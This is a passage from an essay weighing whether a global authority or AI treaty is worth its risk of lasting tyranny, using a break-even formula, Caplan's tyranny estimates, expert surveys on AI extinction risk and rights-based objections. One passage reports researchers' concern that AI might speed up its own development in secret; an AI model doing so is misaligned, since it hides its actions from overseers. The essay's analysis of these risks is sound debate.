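Suppose that an authority would lower the risk of extinction by c percentage points and raise the risk of a lasting tyranny by t points. Let b be how bad the tyranny would be compared with extinction, and k the authority's ordinary costs on the same scale, such as lost growth and everyday restrictions. The authority is worth having if

c > t × b + k

By Caplan's figures, the risk of tyranny rises from 0.1 to 25 per cent, an increase of 24.9 points. The table shows the reduction in extinction risk that would justify this increase if there were no ordinary costs. The last column is for a treaty with a 5 per cent chance of growing into a world state, so the treaty adds only a twentieth as much risk.

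| How bad the tyranny would be | Reduction needed for a world state | Reduction needed for the treaty |
|---|---|---|
| Twice as bad as extinction | 49.8 points | 2.5 points |
| As bad as extinction | 24.9 points | 1.2 points |
| Half as bad | 12.5 points | 0.6 points |
| A fifth as bad | 5.0 points | 0.2 points |

Suppose AI has a 10 per cent chance of causing extinction. If tyranny is as bad as extinction, a world state would not be worth having even if it removed this danger completely, because it would raise the risk of tyranny by 24.9 points to lower the risk of extinction by 10. If tyranny is a fifth as bad, a world state that halved the danger would just break even. The treaty would only need to cut the danger by an eighth, even if tyranny is as bad as extinction.

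The 5 per cent chance that the treaty becomes a world state is only an illustration. If the chance were 20 per cent, the treaty would have to reduce the risk of extinction by about 5 percentage points. A sceptic of treaties can therefore accept the rule and still object that international bodies grow more often than their founders expect, as Caplan does when he cites the European Union. The rule should also count only how much the treaty increases the chance of a world state, since one might come about without it. The treaty might even make a world state less likely if it prevented a disaster, because frightened survivors might demand one.

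Ordinary benefits might outweigh ordinary costs, which would make k negative. In *Strengthening Transnational Governance to Mitigate Risks*, Hughes (2008) tells libertarians that "there are also risks of anarchy". He thinks they worry about a hypothetical totalitarianism while weak international institutions fail to prevent real deaths, such as those of children without sanitation. He claims that the lack of a government in Somalia harmed the average person more than the worst excesses of Stalin's rule did. Even if that were true, it would be weak evidence about a world with nearly two hundred national governments. His point about sanitation is better, but governments could pay for sanitation without creating an authority over themselves.

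Caplan's opposition to world government depends heavily on how little he fears the catastrophes it might prevent. Writing for Econlib (2008), he said that nuclear war was the only threat in the book that gave him pause, and that the others might be no more dangerous to his readers than air travel. More recently, the host of an 80,000 Hours podcast described him as "pretty sceptical" that AI has a meaningful chance of going terribly. If the chance of catastrophe is close to zero, almost any risk of tyranny is too much. But Caplan concedes in his chapter that if humanity were doomed without decisive action, a small probability of totalitarianism would be the lesser evil. He therefore disagrees with the superintelligence treaty at least as much about AI as about government.

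### When a dystopia is an existential catastrophe

The value of b depends partly on what happens after the tyranny ends. Toby Ord writes in *The Precipice* (2020), in a passage quoted by 80,000 Hours, that a dystopia must be a turning point that closes off almost all of humanity's potential to count as an existential catastrophe, but it need not be inescapable or last for millions of years. If humanity would be much more likely to go extinct or collapse than to recover once the regime fell, the dystopia was an existential catastrophe, but if all its chances of success were still open, it was a dark age.

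By this test, many of the regimes in Caplan's estimate might count as dark ages. A government could last a thousand years, fall, and leave people able to rebuild, with most of humanity's history still ahead. Nobody knows what proportion of such regimes would ruin the future for good, but suppose that one in five would, and that this would be as bad as extinction. Someone who cared only about humanity's long-term potential would then set b at a fifth, and a world state that halved a 10 per cent risk would be barely acceptable.

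A dark age could still be an immense evil. If the population stayed at eight billion and people lived for about 73 years, a thousand-year tyranny would rule some 110 billion people, nearly as many as have ever lived. Anyone who cares about those people as well as what comes afterwards should set b higher than Ord's test alone suggests.

Caplan thinks an eternity of totalitarianism might be worse than extinction. He observes that even under the Khmer Rouge, which had the highest death rate of any totalitarian regime, three-quarters of Cambodians were still alive after three years. Survival does not show that life was worth living, but most people who have lived under totalitarian governments seem to have wanted to go on living. They could also hope that the regime would end, which people under a permanent one could not reasonably do.

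A world government could also be bad without being totalitarian. *Singleton* addresses people who would reject any world government that lacked some favourite safeguard, such as private gun ownership or American-style freedom of speech. Some democracies today probably lack that safeguard, and the post questions whether life in them is so intolerable that extinction would be better. Few people would say it is. Living under a world government as free as an ordinary democracy is therefore an ordinary drawback, and only a much worse government justifies a high value of b.

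### Weaknesses in the calculation

Caplan's figures cover a thousand years, whereas most estimates of the risk from AI cover a century or less. The example of the 10 per cent risk therefore counts ten centuries of tyranny risk under a world state but perhaps only one century of the protection it would provide. This comparison is fair only if the danger from AI soon passes and the world state continues after it.

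The result changes greatly under other assumptions about time. If a world state's risk of tyranny were constant, 25 per cent over a thousand years would be about 2.8 per cent in the first century. Removing a 10 per cent risk of extinction would then easily justify a world state, provided that people could dissolve it after a hundred years. If instead a 10 per cent risk of extinction returned every century, the chance of extinction within a thousand years would be 65 per cent, and halving the risk in each century would reduce it to 40 per cent. That 25-point reduction is just enough to justify a world state even if tyranny is as bad as extinction.

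The inputs are also guesses. Caplan acknowledges the "complexity and guesswork" behind his figures and admits that they are harder to refine than the odds of an asteroid impact. He rightly adds that the difficulty of measuring the risk of tyranny is a poor reason to take it less seriously. But different guesses can reverse the conclusion. If a world state raised the risk of tyranny by 5 points instead of 24.9, removing a 10 per cent risk of extinction would be worthwhile at any value of b below two.

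*Singleton* notes the psychologist Philip Tetlock's finding that experts are not very good at predicting political events, and that some simple algorithms do better. It recommends dividing the problem into parts and testing a model of each part against history. Researchers could, for instance, estimate how often democracies become dictatorships in countries with different levels of surveillance. But no historical case can test the step that matters most to Caplan, the loss of all neighbouring states.

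The most serious mistake is to treat a correlation as a cause. Caplan's 25 per cent is the probability of lasting tyranny if the number of countries falls to one for whatever reason. It is not an estimate of what would happen if democracies deliberately founded a world authority. In some of the futures with a single state, a totalitarian power conquered everyone else, so the tyranny produced the single state. If one in five single states began this way and all of these became lasting tyrannies, they would account for 20 of Caplan's 25 percentage points. The remaining 5 points would be spread over the other four-fifths, so a world state founded in some other way would have about a 6 per cent chance of lasting tyranny.

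Caplan could reply that he thinks conquest of this kind is very unlikely, since he expects any world government to begin democratically. Most of his 25 per cent would then reflect the risk that a democratic world state becomes corrupt, and 24.9 points might be close to his real view. People who think superintelligence could let one country subjugate the rest should not use his figure this way.

His figures for genetic testing have a similar problem. He thinks such tests could help a totalitarian party exclude sceptics, yet his estimate falls from 5 to 3 per cent if they become cheap and parents stay free to use them. He suggests that parents might use the tests to avoid having a future Stalin, in which case the tests themselves would reduce the risk. But a government that leaves parents alone for centuries is also probably not turning totalitarian, and the lower figure may partly reflect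 that.

### Current estimates of the danger from AI

Estimates of the danger from AI vary even more than estimates of tyranny. The 2023 survey of AI researchers that Scher and colleagues cite also asked for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of power. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports the 1,321 answers. The median was 5 per cent, but a minority gave very high answers, which raised the mean to 16.2 per cent. Forecasters in an earlier tournament on existential risk put the chance of extinction from AI this century at about 3 per cent.

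The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) asked a panel of experts in May and June 2026 how likely AI was to kill more than a tenth of the world's people within a five-year period by 2100. The median estimate was 2 per cent if AI was still only a capable assistant in 2030, and 10 per cent if by then it could match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks.

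Some people who build or study AI are far more worried. Scher and colleagues cite Bengio's 2023 estimate of a 20 per cent chance of catastrophe and Amodei's range of 10 to 25 per cent. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) collects more recent statements. Evan Hubinger, the head of alignment at Anthropic, put the risk of extinction within a decade above 10 per cent. Geoffrey Irving, who used to work at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50 per cent without specifying a period. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70 per cent within three years without regulation or a coordinated slowdown.

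These people know the technology well, but they are a poor sample of expert opinion, because those with alarming views are more likely to state them publicly. Such selection can have a large effect. Before an event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience gave a mean estimate of 50.5 per cent on a question very similar to the one in the 2023 survey, about three times the researchers' mean.

The institute's two scenarios come closest to providing the estimate required for the break-even rule, because the 8-point difference between them suggests how much a treaty could reduce risk by slowing AI down. But the 8 points refer to catastrophes that kill a tenth of humanity, not to extinction. If one in five of these catastrophes ended in extinction, slower progress would reduce the risk of extinction by 1.6 points. This would justify the treaty in the table even if tyranny is as bad as extinction, but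 not a world state, which would have to reduce the risk by 5 points even if tyranny is a fifth as bad. The calculation also assumes that a treaty could keep progress slow for as long as necessary, and that the slower progress itself would cause the lower risk.

### Current estimates of power concentration

There are no comparable estimates of the risk of a permanent world tyranny caused by AI, though experts take the concentration of power seriously. Field, Douglas and Krueger (2026) interviewed 25 leading researchers in August and September 2025 for *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions*. The two concerns the researchers raised most often were the concentration of power and the possibility that AI might speed up its own development in secret.

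In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026) asked 272 experts in late 2025 about 24 risks from AI. The experts gave power centralisation more than a 10 per cent chance of a catastrophic outcome within five years, even with practical safeguards. The study counted an outcome as catastrophic if it caused more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or severe harm that is hard to measure, such as a worldwide collapse of democracy. The experts might have had any of these in mind, so their figure can't serve as an estimate of the risk of lasting tyranny.

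The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert sees roughly a 25 per cent chance that two of today's eight largest democratic economies will become authoritarian by 2040 if AI progresses rapidly. That would be a grave loss of freedom, but most of the eight would still be democracies, and people could still move between countries.

80,000 Hours' *Extreme power concentration* ranks the danger that AI will give a few people control over all important decisions as one of the world's most pressing problems. It describes some of the causes, such as the replacement of human workers, as "decently likely", but gives no overall probability. The charity ranks stable totalitarianism lower because it requires more unlikely steps.

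These dangers exist even without a global authority, so the rise in the risk of tyranny (t) should be measured from the risk that people would face anyway. If the chance of lasting tyranny through AI is 10 per cent in a world of separate states, and the chance of lasting tyranny under a world state is 25 per cent, t is 15 points. If an authority could prevent such seizures of power and had only a 5 per cent chance of becoming a tyranny itself, t would be negative. The authority would then be worth having even if it prevented no extinctions, as long as its ordinary drawbacks were small. Libertarians who believe that competition between states will keep power dispersed would reject these figures, but they would still need their own estimate.

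### Precaution on both sides

Advocates of strong global rules often appeal to the precautionary principle. Under its strict form, society should avoid an action that might cause a catastrophe, even if the probability is low or unknown. Somin answers that the principle, if it is valid at all, applies to political risks as well as environmental ones. A world state might lead to permanent tyranny, so precaution also counts against creating one.

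This is a good reply to anyone who demands proof that AI is safe but doesn't demand the same of a world authority. However, it doesn't show that people should reject the authority. Applied consistently, the strict principle forbids both creating an authority, which might lead to tyranny, and doing without one, which might lead to extinction. Choosing the option whose worst outcome is least bad doesn't help either, because either option could lead to extinction or permanent tyranny.

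A more useful form of precaution is to keep options open. States that refuse a world authority today can still create one in ten years, whereas they might be unable to abolish one that had become a tyranny. This favours waiting, and Somin could use the argument for dangers that grow slowly. But waiting is safe only if there will be time to act later. If the chance of an uncontrollable AI system appearing is 1 per cent a year, the chance of one appearing during a ten-year wait is nearly 10 per cent. Keeping options open also favours institutions that can be undone, such as a treaty that expires unless its members renew it.

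### The objection to adding up harms

Some libertarians would reject the break-even rule even if everyone agreed on the numbers. The rule weighs the suffering of people an authority would oppress against the lives of others it would save, as if a single person experienced both. John Rawls, who was not a libertarian, complained in 1971 that utilitarianism "does not take seriously the distinction between persons", and Nozick agreed. A person may accept a painful operation to live longer, but someone who goes to prison so that others can be safer gets nothing in return.

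Nozick treats rights as limits on what anyone may do, rather than as goods to maximize. On his view, an official may not imprison an innocent person even to stop others from wrongly imprisoning two people. This rules out the mass detention of innocent people that Bostrom expects in a world with easy nukes.

Defenders of a global authority can answer that extinction is a special case, because everybody would die. Suppose the authority lowered each person's chance of dying in a catastrophe by 5 percentage points and raised their chance of living under a tyranny by 3. Anyone who thought tyranny no worse than death would be better off, and nobody would be sacrificed for someone else's benefit. This answer is weaker than it seems, because dissidents and unpopular minorities would face a much greater danger of tyranny than officials would. Also, the fact that people would benefit from the authority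 doesn't mean they have consented to it.

The value of b also depends on how one treats future generations. Much of the usual case against extinction rests on the number of people who would never be born. Many defenders of rights think that people who never exist have no rights, so on their view extinction wrongs only the eight billion people it kills. A thousand-year tyranny would violate the rights of everyone who lived under it, perhaps 110 billion people. If the number of people wronged were all that mattered, the tyranny would be about fourteen times as bad as extinction. Nozick would object to this sum too, and killing a person is usually a graver wrong than censoring one. But the sum shows why someone who takes rights seriously might set b far above one.

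A theory that ignored all consequences would also be hard to accept. If searching one innocent person's house were the only way to save humanity, most people would think the search permissible, and Nozick left open whether rights give way in such cases. But a theory that allows exceptions for catastrophes needs a threshold for how probable the catastrophe must be. A one-in-a-thousand chance of extinction amounts to eight million expected deaths, and somebody has to decide whether that is enough. Risk estimates would then determine when an exception applies, but a policy would not be justified just because its expected benefits outweighed its expected harms.

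The objection is also weaker against inspecting a data centre than against watching everyone on earth, because the company that owns the data centre may be violating other people's rights.
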